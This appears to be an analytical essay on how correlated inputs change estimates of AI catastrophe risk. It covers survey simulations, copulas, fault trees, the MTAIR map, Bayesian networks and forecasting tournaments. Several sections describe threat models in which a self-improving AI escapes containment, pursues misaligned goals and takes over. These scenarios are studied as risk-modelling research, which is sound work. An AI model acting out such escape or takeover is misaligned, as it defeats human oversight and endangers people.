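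The 18.7% is higher because the author averaged the answers to each question differently, using the geometric mean of their odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). This gives a lot of weight to answers close to 100%. The author then used the same kind of average across the simulated worlds, where it gives a lot of weight to risks close to zero. Changing the average within each question lowers the estimate from 18.7% to 9.7%, and changing the average across worlds then lowers it to 1.6%. Uncertainty about the inputs doesn't lower either figure unless the average also changes.

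### How much the survey answers were linked

The author acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Respondents who gave one answer below 10% tended to give others. Five people gave exactly one such answer, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four, so all 19 low answers came from ten of the 42 respondents. If a program samples each parameter independently from the same answers, at least 37% of its simulated worlds will contain a low answer, compared with 24% of respondents.

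A commenter suggested comparing the simulated worlds with the respondents' own products, and the author did the calculation.

| | Answers drawn separately | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean and puts it slightly above the Future Fund's own 15%. The geometric mean of odds, in the second row, changes less. Dependence does affect it, raising it from 12.5% to 17.2% in the example with two inputs, but the effect mostly disappears for small risks, where odds and probabilities are almost the same. Some respondents also skipped questions, which accounts for part of the difference between the columns.

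The author thought that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, which seemed too much to ignore but too little to invalidate an estimate already uncertain by a factor of ten. As part of the defence, the author merged two pairs of closely related premises into single premises, leaving four to draw. The geometric mean hardly changed, although there were somewhat fewer very low-risk worlds. But the geometric mean would hardly change even if the premises were strongly linked, so only the fall in low-risk worlds is informative, and it suggests that dependence matters.

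Keeping each respondent's answers together isn't necessarily right either, because it treats them as a complete account of how the world might be. The commenter who suggested the comparison pointed out that this makes sense if the answers are correlated because of the structure of the problem, but not if the correlation comes mainly from errors in reasoning. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so the 17.3% figure shows how much the choice matters but isn't a corrected estimate.

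A few extreme answers also had a large influence. When the author removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Which mean to bet on

The contest asked for probabilities that people would be willing to bet on. One commenter noted that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points (0.076 × 0.35) to the overall chance of catastrophe, so somebody who accepts the simulation can't consistently put that chance at 1.6%.

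A second commenter described a game with two coins, which a player wins only if both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or 98% of the time. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean of these is 25%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%. If the player gains $80 for winning and pays $20 for losing, the game is worth playing when the chance of winning is above 20%. The game earns $5 on average, but a player who trusted the geometric mean would turn it down.

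The author replied that both averages were defensible, that the preference for the geometric one was weak, and that the essay was mainly an argument for looking at whole distributions. The contest also did not require entrants to share the Future Fund's idea of probability.

There is a reasonable case for the geometric mean of odds when several people forecast the same event. Commenters cited two large evaluations in which it outperformed other ways of pooling forecasts. But the forecaster whose summary they relied on recommended the arithmetic mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and simulated worlds are mutually exclusive. The commenter with the coin game proposed pooling people's answers to each question with the geometric mean of odds, running the simulation, and taking the arithmetic mean of the results. If the draws are independent and the pooled answers are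 the means of the distributions, this method gives 18.7% again.

For betting, I think the objection decides the question in favour of the arithmetic mean, provided the simulated worlds have the right weights. For policy, the author's case is stronger. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and its owner then learns that houses wired by one local electrician have a 50% chance and all others have 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to replace it. Similarly, the author wants funders to find out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and to have a plan for each.

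This works only if the distribution describes something that people could find out. A 10% risk can be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. The right strategy may differ between these cases, but the survey's respondents gave single numbers, which don't distinguish them. Another commenter imagined one respondent who thinks survival depends on a coin toss in 2040, and another who thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or very hard. Both would answer 50%. The spread in the essay's results comes from disagreement between respondents, and it would be the same whichever of these views they held.

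The comparison with alien civilisations has a similar weakness. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none. The average number of civilisations is therefore a poor guide to the probability that there are none. The AI simulation, however, already averages probabilities. If a coin toss decided between a 3% and a 33% risk of extinction, the risk before the toss would be 18%.

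### When the timing of one event affects another

The same author's follow-up essay changed the structure of the model instead of the probabilities. Carlsmith's chain estimates the probability that a series of events will happen, but doesn't account for whether something else will happen first. In the follow-up, an unrelated disaster or a solution to alignment that removes the risk can happen before an AI catastrophe. Each step takes a certain amount of time, and the first outcome to occur is the result for that simulated world.

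To isolate the effect of timing, the author fixed each probability at its mean and drew only the dates at random from the survey. The version without a race therefore gives a risk of 9.8%, close to the arithmetic mean in the first essay and far from that essay's headline figure of 1.6%. Adding the race lowers the risk by about a third, to 6.7%. Part of that reduction is not an improvement, because it comes from unrelated disasters happening first.

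The respondents' median dates were between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for a solution to alignment. A model that used only the medians would always place the solution after catastrophe, but about 20% of respondents expected the solution to come strictly before catastrophe. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk in the model, because researchers have longer to work on alignment.

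Timing makes factors dependent even if nothing else connects them, since a late invention of AI is evidence that the alignment problem will be solved in time. But the dates may also be linked. Suppose one respondent expects catastrophe in 2035 and alignment in 2040, while another expects them in 2060 and 2065. Both think alignment will come too late. If a program draws the two dates separately, a quarter of its simulated worlds will pair the 2060 catastrophe with the 2040 solution, so alignment will come in time, which neither respondent expected. With other answers, the error could go in the opposite direction. The follow-up describes picking dates at random from the set of survey answers, so it may have this problem, and the fall to 6.7% could be too large or too small.

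### Copulas

A program can link its draws without making them identical. The standard tool is a copula, a function that describes how the ranks of several quantities are related, separately from each quantity's distribution. An analyst can therefore change the copula while keeping every input's distribution the same.

In the most common version, the Gaussian copula, the program first draws two numbers from a bell curve with a chosen correlation. It converts each into a percentile, so that a number higher than 70% of the curve becomes 70. Then it takes the value at that percentile in the corresponding input's distribution. For the two inputs that are equally likely to be 10% or 90%, a percentile above 50 gives 90% and anything lower gives 10%. The mean product is 25% when the bell-curve numbers have a correlation of zero, 30% at 0.5, 34% at 0.8, and 41% at 1.

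The analyst still has to choose the correlation, and the choice of copula can matter too. In a Gaussian copula, dependence weakens at the extremes, so the very highest values of two inputs rarely occur together unless the correlation is close to perfect. Other copulas make them occur together more often. Two simulations with the same input distributions and overall correlation can therefore produce different shares of very high-risk worlds.

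Perrier (2025) proposes using copulas with Monte Carlo simulation to model how AI changes the combined risk of a process with several parts. Perrier also notes the lack of data on AI's effects for estimating distributions. The same shortage makes it hard to estimate how the inputs are linked. With survey data, a simpler method is to draw one respondent each time and use all of that person's answers. When an analyst can name the inputs' common cause, the program can draw that cause's state first and then the other inputs given that state, which shows readers why the inputs are linked.

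The same choice arises in simulations of AI progress, which forecast dates rather than catastrophes. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* predicts when a leading company will have an AI system that can do all the coding work of the company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The other starts from the predicted date when AI systems will reach the top of a research benchmark and adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps.

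When a model adds times instead of multiplying probabilities, dependence between the times changes the spread of the result but not its mean. Suppose two gaps each take one year or three years to close, with equal probability. The average total is four years whether or not the two times are linked. But the chance that the total is only two years is 25% if the times are independent and 50% if the gaps are always both short or both long. A forecast that ignores such a link will understate the chance of very early and very late dates.

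To find out whether a simulation links its inputs, one has to read its code and look for a shared draw, a table of correlations or a copula. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model: Dec 2025 Update* (2025) explains that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses, so a correlation between two guessed inputs would usually have to be a guess as well. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding into one weighted forecast. Even if the draws within each method are linked correctly, the three methods can share an error, for instance if recent progress turns out to be a poor guide to future progress.

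### Belief and Plausibility

Some risk analysts think a single probability, or even a distribution of probabilities, is the wrong way to express ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends two other measures for AI. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because two sides are known not to have one. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that single figure doesn't show the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 that comes from the unseen sides.

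To combine experts' views, an analyst splits each one into certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to one. Dempster's rule then multiplies the experts' figures, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain there will be none, and another is 20% and 80% certain. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which Dempster's rule discards, giving a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%, lower than either expert's figure. Yager's rule, an alternative, counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

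If the experts instead assign their remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, neither has evidence against catastrophe, and the combined Belief rises to 32%. The same initial figures of 15% and 20% can thus lead to 4.2% or 32%, depending on whether the experts assign the rest to no catastrophe or to ignorance.

Lohn notes that both rules assume the experts are independent. Multiplying their figures counts each expert's view as new evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric mean of their figures and rescales it. For the two experts who are certain about the remainder, this gives about 17%, which is between their original views.

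The error from wrongly assuming independence grows quickly with the number of experts. Suppose ten experts have read the same report, and each assigns 20% to catastrophe and 80% to safety. Dempster's rule combines these into a Belief in catastrophe of about one in a million. If they assign the 80% to ignorance instead, the rule gives 89%. Logarithmic pooling gives 20% in both cases, which is sensible because all ten are relying on the same evidence.

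The independence in these rules is between sources of evidence, so it doesn't determine how the premises of an argument depend on one another. Ten experts could have entirely separate evidence about two safeguards that could fail from a common cause, or the same evidence about two unrelated safeguards. Belief and Plausibility make ignorance about each factor easier to see, but an analyst who combines the factors still needs to specify how they are related or report a range such as the Fréchet bounds.

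Lohn acknowledges that the different rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities, which they have practised more. Lohn mainly argues that asking separately about evidence for and against catastrophe would show where people disagree. Two experts might both say 25%, one after weighing a lot of evidence and the other after finding almost none, and a simulation using only their probabilities would treat them as identical.

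## Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network requires the modeller to draw the connections between factors in a diagram, whereas in a simulation they can link two inputs without saying why the two are related. Each factor is a node, and each arrow runs from one node, the parent, to another, the child. Every child has a table giving its probability for each combination of its parents' states.

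### How a network represents dependence

If two safeguards each fail half the time, a modeller who draws them as two nodes with no arrows has to supply only those two probabilities, and the network gives a 25% chance that both fail. If the modeller adds a shared parent node for whether AI safety is hard or easy, they have to supply five numbers: the probability that safety is hard, and four failure probabilities, one for each safeguard in each state. With the values used earlier (an even chance of either state, and failure rates of 90% if safety is hard and 10% if it is easy), the chance that both fail rises to 41%.

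The safeguards in this network are conditionally independent, which means that for someone who knows the state, the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. This assumption reduces the number of probabilities the modeller has to estimate. Without it, three yes-or-no factors require seven, because they have eight possible combinations and the last probability follows from the other seven. Ten factors have 1,024 combinations and require 1,023 probabilities, but only 19 if nine of the factors depend only on the tenth. Each arrow the modeller leaves out is therefore an assumption, and using fewer probabilities is justified only to the extent that these assumptions hold.

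A direct arrow from the first safeguard to the second could produce the same 41%. The modeller would enter a 50% chance that the first fails, an 82% chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and an 18% chance if it hasn't. Nobody could tell from records of the two safeguards alone which diagram is right, but the difference matters if engineers rebuild the first safeguard so that it never fails. The second safeguard's failure rate would then fall to 18% if the direct arrow represents a real effect, but stay at 50% if the hidden state was responsible. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, also worked out the mathematics for predicting the effects of such interventions.

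Bayesian networks can also represent dependence that appears only after an observation. Suppose an AI accident has two possible causes, a careless developer or a flaw in a common training method. Each is present 10% of the time, independently of the other, and either is enough to cause the accident. Once the accident has happened, the chance that the training method is flawed rises to 53%. If investigators then find that the developer was careless, it falls back to 10%. A forecaster who made only the first update would greatly overestimate the chance of a flaw.

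### Fault trees and superintelligence

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down through the events that could produce it. An AND gate means all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of the method to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report on nuclear power.

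Analysts usually treat the events at the bottom of a fault tree as independent, so an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. They can include a common cause by making it a separate event and placing it in every branch it affects. But a fault tree has no table for recording that one event makes another somewhat more likely.

The most detailed fault tree for AI catastrophe comes from Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Their scenario starts with a "seed AI" that can repeatedly improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Six conditions must all hold for catastrophe:

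- superintelligence is possible by this route;
- people build a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

Further layers show how each condition could come about. A seed AI could arise by several alternative routes, including copying a whole human brain. That route requires a sufficiently detailed scan, a digital translation of the scan, and a working simulation.

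The six conditions have the same form as Carlsmith's chain, but Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Anyone who supplies probabilities must decide whether they are marginal or conditional. Assessing each condition alone and multiplying the results would repeat the error that Carlsmith's wording avoids.

Barrett and Baum are unusually open about not knowing how some events combine. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, one of them a catch-all for other measures, and join the four failures with a gate labelled "AND/OR?". If any one measure is enough for safety, a problem arises only when all four fail, but if the measures work only in combination, a single failure causes a problem. For example, giving the AI safe goals might not help if its goals change as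 it improves itself. The table shows how much the choice of gate matters if each measure fails half the time.

| How the four failures relate | All must fail (AND) | One failure is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 94% |
| Hidden hard or easy state | 33% | 67% |
| Always together | 50% | 50% |

The choice of gate matters most when the failures are independent and makes no difference when they always occur together. A modeller who thinks a single underlying difficulty determines whether all four measures work can therefore worry less about how the measures combine. For other modellers, the choice of gate may cause more error than the assumption of independence.

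Gates are also easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence, but in their next sentence they require both failures. If each failure has an independent 50% chance, the probability that containment fails is 75% on the first reading and 25% on the second.

They add an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network that also includes decisions, to the fault tree. One decision is whether to set up boards that review risky research. Arrows run from this decision to the different ways of building a seed AI and to the possibility that developers build a superintelligence without any containment. The boards are therefore a common cause of events in separate branches. Suppose there is a 50% chance of effective boards. Without them, developers build a seed AI 80% of the time and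 containment fails 70% of the time. With them, the figures are 40% and 30%. Both events then happen 34% of the time, whereas multiplying their average probabilities, 60% and 50%, gives only 30%.

Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow for each event that a decision affects, because the decision's influence may differ between events. Encouraging safety research, for example, needs 30 arrows. They meant the model as a foundation for later quantitative work, which would have to estimate 30 strengths for this policy alone.

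### The MTAIR map

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the disagreements behind different views of AI risk. It showed which hypotheses supported which others but gave no probabilities. Two people could use it to trace a dispute back to its cruxes, the questions whose answers would noticeably change their conclusions.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project aimed to extend this diagram and eventually turn it into a quantitative model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) collects eight posts by members of the team. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded its first year.

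The map consists of modules, each a smaller diagram. Some cover inputs, such as progress in computer hardware, progress in AI methods, neuroscience, and competition to build powerful systems. Another covers analogies, such as what human evolution suggests about how hard intelligence is to produce. These feed into modules on how people might develop high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that matches human abilities), how fast its capabilities might then grow, and whether training might produce systems that pursue their own goals.

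Further modules cover attempts to prevent harm. Developers might align a system before they build it, or keep it open to correction and fix problems as they appear. The map ends in two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a misaligned system or a coalition gains enough advantage to take over. The other is a gradual loss of control that need not involve anyone seizing power.

One crux is whether high-level machine intelligence will be an agent that plans to achieve its aims. This affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors, though whether either is feasible is a separate debate. If a system would try to improve itself and is able to, very rapid growth in capabilities becomes more likely, which affects the chance of catastrophe. Agency may matter more for a takeover than for a gradual loss of control.

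The MTAIR team gave no numbers for this path, but invented ones show how a network would use them. Suppose rapid growth has a 40% probability if the systems are agents and 10% if they aren't, and a takeover has a 30% probability after rapid growth and 10% otherwise. Someone who raises their probability that the systems will be agents from 50% to 90% should then raise their probability of rapid growth from 25% to 37%, but their probability of a takeover only from 15% to 17.4%. Influence weakens with each uncertain step, so a disputed question may change the final estimate very little unless it also affects the outcome by another path.

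The analogies module is a possible common cause because it informs estimates of both when high-level machine intelligence will arrive and how fast its capabilities will grow afterwards. Someone who decides that intelligence evolved easily might expect both an early arrival and fast growth. A forecaster who estimated the two separately would give too little probability to futures with both, which leave people the least time to prepare.

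The team built the map in Analytica, a program for drawing and running decision models. An arrow in the map means that information about one node should change the estimate for another, and it doesn't always represent a cause. Such arrows are enough for working out what to believe. But the team also wanted to help people choose between safety strategies, which requires knowing which arrows represent causes, as the rebuilt safeguard shows.

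In 2021 the quantitative work was still mostly at the planning stage. The team intended to ask experts for probabilities, let users replace them with their own, and calculate the chance of each outcome by Monte Carlo simulation. The last of the eight posts was about how to collect the experts' answers. The summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) described an initial version of the software that could accept probability estimates, but it is unclear whether the team ever collected expert values for the whole map. The numbers it later published are for a much smaller model and come mainly from Open Philanthropy's reviewers.

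### Carlsmith's argument in Analytica

That smaller model accompanies the article *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. It has about 150 objects, but Carlsmith's chain is its only detailed account of how a catastrophe would happen. Users can enter their own values for the chain's six probabilities or select those of any reviewer.

The MTAIR team wanted to combine this argument with what forecasters call the outside view, which judges a prediction by how similar predictions have fared. The article discusses five comparisons:

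- humans have displaced other species, and AI might displace humans in the same way;
- past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, partly because people underestimate how others will respond to a warning;
- it would be surprising if this century turned out to be the most important in history, although unusually fast economic growth is a reason to think it might be;
- long-range forecasts made without regular feedback have a poor record;
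- people often overestimate how much a new technology will change the world.

A user judges how strongly such considerations point to a catastrophe, on a scale from 0 to 1, and chooses how much weight to give Carlsmith's argument relative to them. A weight of 3 makes his argument count three times as much as the outside view. If a user arrives at 9% from Carlsmith's argument and 2% from the outside view, the weighted average is about 7% with a weight of 3 and 5.5% with equal weights. Participants in a later workshop on the model preferred equal weights, which gave the outside view more influence than the default.

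The diagram shows the considerations behind the outside-view numbers as shaded boxes with dashed arrows. These are prompts for the user, and the program doesn't use them in any calculation. If the same doubt about abstract arguments lowers a user's answers to both Carlsmith's premises and the outside-view questions, the model can't represent that.

The model also treats the answers to the six premises as independent, although the team says that the covariances are probably not zero. The team reports no run with linked inputs, but the reviewers' answers allow a rough check. To describe the spread of opinion, the program fits a curve to the reviewers' answers for each premise, draws from the six curves separately, and multiplies the draws. The result implies that about 5% of experts would put the risk above 27%. But three of the twelve reviewers (25%), Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, gave answers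 whose product is about 30% or more.

Twelve people are a small sample, and the shape of the fitted curves may explain some of the difference. Still, drawing each answer separately should produce a gap in this direction, because it will rarely generate a set of answers like those of the three reviewers who answered high on nearly every question.

Workshop participants also identified a possible common cause. They pointed out that Carlsmith's fourth premise, about misaligned systems doing great damage, averages over very different worlds. In some, developers have already deployed well-behaved systems that can help with defence. In others, early accidents have led to a strong response, or a misaligned system has improved too quickly for anyone to react. The type of world also affects whether the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, so a Bayesian network could make it a parent of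 both premises. This would require a probability for each type of world and a set of conditional probabilities for each premise.

### A network with eleven factors

An entrant in the Future Fund contest that prompted *'Dissolving' AI Risk* built a network of that kind, with numbers in every table. The entrant, an expert in modelling complicated inferences but not in AI, borrowed the structure from criminal trials. In this network, an AI system needs the means to cause a catastrophe, a motive (misaligned goals) and an opportunity (the ability to escape human control). Somebody must also have built the system, and people must have an incentive to build and deploy it.

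These five factors depend on five others. Three of them are whether a viable design for AGI exists, whether building it is feasible and affordable, and whether the systems that society relies on are vulnerable. The other two are whether the people in charge fail to understand those systems and whether the AI's dangerous features are hidden from them. The eleventh factor is the catastrophe. The tables contain 73 numbers. Without any assumptions of conditional independence, eleven factors would require 2,047. Of the 73 numbers, 43 are zero by definition. For example, an AI that nobody has built can't cause a catastrophe.

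The entrant took some of the remaining 30 from published analyses, including Carlsmith's, and described others as placeholders that needed research. A program then varied them at random, 10,000 times for each year. The average risk was 1.7% by 2070 (with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points) and 6.5% by 2100. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070 raised the 2070 average to 5.3%.

The results don't include a version without links, but one can be calculated from the published tables. With every input at its central value, the full network gives 1.6%, close to the simulation's average. The table compares this figure with the results when some links are missing or stronger.

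| Version of the network | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| The five main factors treated as independent | 0.5% |
| Only the shared need for a viable design kept | 1.8% |
| Full network | 1.6% |
| Full network, but visible dangers don't reduce the incentive | 2.9% |
| Full network, with misaligned goals and escape from control always together | 2.3% |
| Full network, with a viable design and an affordable build always together | 2.4% |

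Removing the links cuts the estimate to about a third of its original value. Most of the drop comes from ignoring one common cause. An AI system can exist, have misaligned goals, escape control and gain dangerous power only if somebody finds a workable design. Multiplying the marginal probabilities therefore counts the 35% chance that there is no such design four times instead of once.

The incentive works in the opposite direction. When people can see that a system has misaligned goals and can escape control, the chance that they still want the system falls from 80% to 1%. This negative dependence lowers the risk from 2.9% to 1.6%. The entrant calls the 1% figure speculative, and competition might lead some developers to deploy a system despite visible dangers. If the figure were 30%, the total risk would be 2.1%.

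The last two rows concern links that the entrant left out or made weak. The network gives a viable design a 65% probability and an affordable build 65%, with no arrow between them, so both happen only 42% of the time. Carlsmith gave a single 65% to AI systems being both possible and affordable to build. If the same advances would bring both, splitting his premise in two lowers the estimate for no good reason. The network also has no node for how hard alignment is. Misaligned goals and escape from control share a parent, the failure to understand society's systems, but its effect is weak, raising the chance of both only from 46.2% to 47.2% when a viable design exists.

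Every figure in the table falls within one standard deviation of the entrant's average, a range from 0.4% to 2.9%. In this network, uncertainty about the numbers matters at least as much as uncertainty about the links. Varying the numbers at random spreads the estimate in both directions, but leaving out a strong positive link between events that must all happen always lowers it.

### Extracting networks from texts

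Building a Bayesian network by hand can take weeks, which may be one reason so few arguments about AI risk have one. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to build one in minutes. It turns a text into an outline of claims and the claims that support them, then adds probabilities and converts the outline into a network. Meyer tested it on several arguments and reports that it extracted Carlsmith's successfully, but he describes extraction in general as imperfect and the validation as preliminary.

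If the system worked reliably, researchers could build networks from many authors' arguments and compare them. Meyer also wants to connect the networks to prediction markets, so that the estimates change with market prices.

Authors rarely write down everything a network needs, which is a difficulty for any such system. If each of Carlsmith's six premises may depend on all the earlier ones, the network's probability tables contain 63 numbers, but he gives only six. The others cover cases where an earlier premise is false. Many of these are zero or nearly zero, but some matter, such as the chance that his alignment premise is true if incentives are weak, and the chance of a catastrophe that doesn't follow his chain of premises.

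A simpler network, with one arrow from each premise to the next, needs only 11 numbers. But it assumes that once we know whether the fourth premise is true, the third provides no further information about the fifth. In Carlsmith's argument, this would mean that once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, the difficulty of alignment has no further bearing on whether people can stop them, which few readers would accept. A language model that used the simpler network, or filled the gaps in the larger one with plausible guesses, would be adding assumptions to Carlsmith's argument, and a reader would have to check which numbers and arrows came from the text.

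### Networks for AI-enabled cyberattacks

More recent quantitative work has mostly moved to risks for which some data exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models from SaferAI, a non-profit. Each model estimates the yearly economic damage from one kind of attack. The models do not directly estimate existential risk, but they are useful here because the team had to deal with the same problem of dependence.

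Each model combines four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success depends on a series of steps, such as gaining initial access to a network. The team first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on case studies, reports on past attacks and expert review, and represented the estimates as a Bayesian network. It then estimated how the factors would change as AI systems scored higher on two tests of hacking ability. Nine cybersecurity experts gave these estimates for one model. For the rest, the team used language models instructed to answer as experts would.

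In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised expected damage above the level without AI. Expected damage rose further if AI could reliably solve every task in the tests. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and they don't compare linked and unlinked factors in their headline results.

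Two features of the method preserve some dependence. All the factors depend on the same test scores, which therefore act like a shared parent. The program also samples from each expert's answers separately before combining the results, so it never pairs one expert's low estimate of success with another's high estimate of damage. The program in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* constantly mixed experts' estimates in this way.

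Some uncertainty may remain that the scores don't capture. Jackson and colleagues, including Murray and three others from SaferAI, write that most current models assume independent parameters and that this assumption is "rarely justified". They point out that an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Dependence can have a large effect on expected damage because the factors are multiplied together. Suppose that AI either doubles each of the four factors or leaves it unchanged, with equal probability. If the four changes are independent, average damage rises about fivefold. If all four factors double together or not at all, it rises eight and a half times.

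Using language models as experts may introduce another kind of dependence. In the SaferAI study, the models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but the models gave lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers and were less uncertain overall. Jackson and colleagues warn that such answers reflect the models' training data. Ten simulated experts based on one language model could therefore all make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

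*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a Bayesian network, with phishing as a case study. The SaferAI models follow an attack from start to finish, whereas this network represents the wider system, including defences. It is meant to estimate the probability that a risk has crossed a limit. Crossing the limit could trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Because the defences are nodes in the network, a single security improvement can reduce several risks at once.

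### Tables, arrows and missing data

A network's probability tables grow quickly as factors gain parents. A yes-or-no factor with three yes-or-no parents needs eight probabilities, one with five needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to imagine each combination of parent states, including many that seem bizarre, and people already find it hard to suppose that a single unlikely thing is true. One shortcut is to assume that each parent can cause the event on its own and that these causes operate independently. This reduces the ten-parent table to ten numbers, but it reintroduces an independence assumption at a different point in the model.

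Correlations between numerical inputs take less work to specify, but their number grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five parameters has ten pairs, and one with ten parameters has 45. They conclude that this is a strong reason to keep models small, and that estimating the links would sometimes add more uncertainty than it removed. That is sensible for weak links but a poor reason to omit a strong one. In the eleven-factor network, for example, the shared need for a viable design tripled the estimate, and representing it required no correlations.

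A modeller also has to choose which way the arrows run, and arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. Barrett and Baum's review boards, for example, might prevent accidents, but accidents might lead governments to set up review boards. A modeller can represent both effects by copying each node for every year, with arrows running only from one year to the next. An eleven-factor network covering ten years would then have 110 nodes. Jackson and colleagues suggest it might be easier to use a static model and update it often, though participants in their workshop doubted there were enough people and money to keep updating it.

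Bigger networks aren't necessarily more accurate, because modellers can only include the common causes they have thought of. The model with two safeguards and one hidden state includes the difficulty of making AI safe as a common cause, which the more detailed eleven-factor network omits. A detailed diagram may make such an omission harder to notice.

In most fields, modellers would use data to find these errors. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, and with enough records a program can suggest where the arrows should go. There are no such records for existential catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues recommend testing whether small changes to the inputs produce large changes in the result, and whether the same factors remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. These tests can identify which numbers deserve more research, but they can't reveal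 a missing arrow, because it is absent from every version of the model they compare.

Another suggestion from the workshop is to build several models with different structures and compare them. Weather forecasters combine models this way, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe can't be weighted like this because none has a track record. Jackson and colleagues argue that models can still be useful if their estimates of a risk differ, as long as the same safety measures reduce it most in each model.

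Such agreement is reassuring only if the models make different assumptions about dependence. Adding a safety layer with separate weaknesses can reduce the risk more than adding a more reliable one that shares the existing layers' weaknesses. Any model that treats all the layers as independent would rank the more reliable layer higher, so a dozen such models could all produce the same wrong ranking.

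## Forecasting tournaments and conditional questions

Barrett and Baum, the MTAIR team and the contest entrant each chose a structure first and then looked for numbers to put in it. Forecasting tournament organisers start by collecting numbers. They write questions with exact conditions for a yes or no answer, and many people estimate the probability of a yes to each question.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for superforecasters and specialists. The specialists included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and staff of existential-risk think tanks. One question was whether AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster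 0.38%. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

The two groups were much closer on near-term questions. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. But neither these forecasts nor the extinction forecasts show how much an earlier medal should change the estimated probability of extinction.

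### What separate questions leave open

Suppose a superforecaster gives a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and a 20% chance that AI causes a deadly accident by 2030. Given these two answers, the chance of extinction after such an accident could be anywhere from zero to 1.9% (0.38% divided by 20%). If it is zero, an accident would eliminate the risk, perhaps by leading to strict laws. A chance of 1.9% would mean that every path to extinction includes an accident by 2030, so there would be no risk left if that year passed without one. Tournament organizers have to ask for the conditional probability to learn which is closer to the superforecaster's view.

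In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. These correlations are across forecasters, like those among Carlsmith's reviewers, so they don't show how likely a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe are to occur together.

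### Two camps look for cruxes

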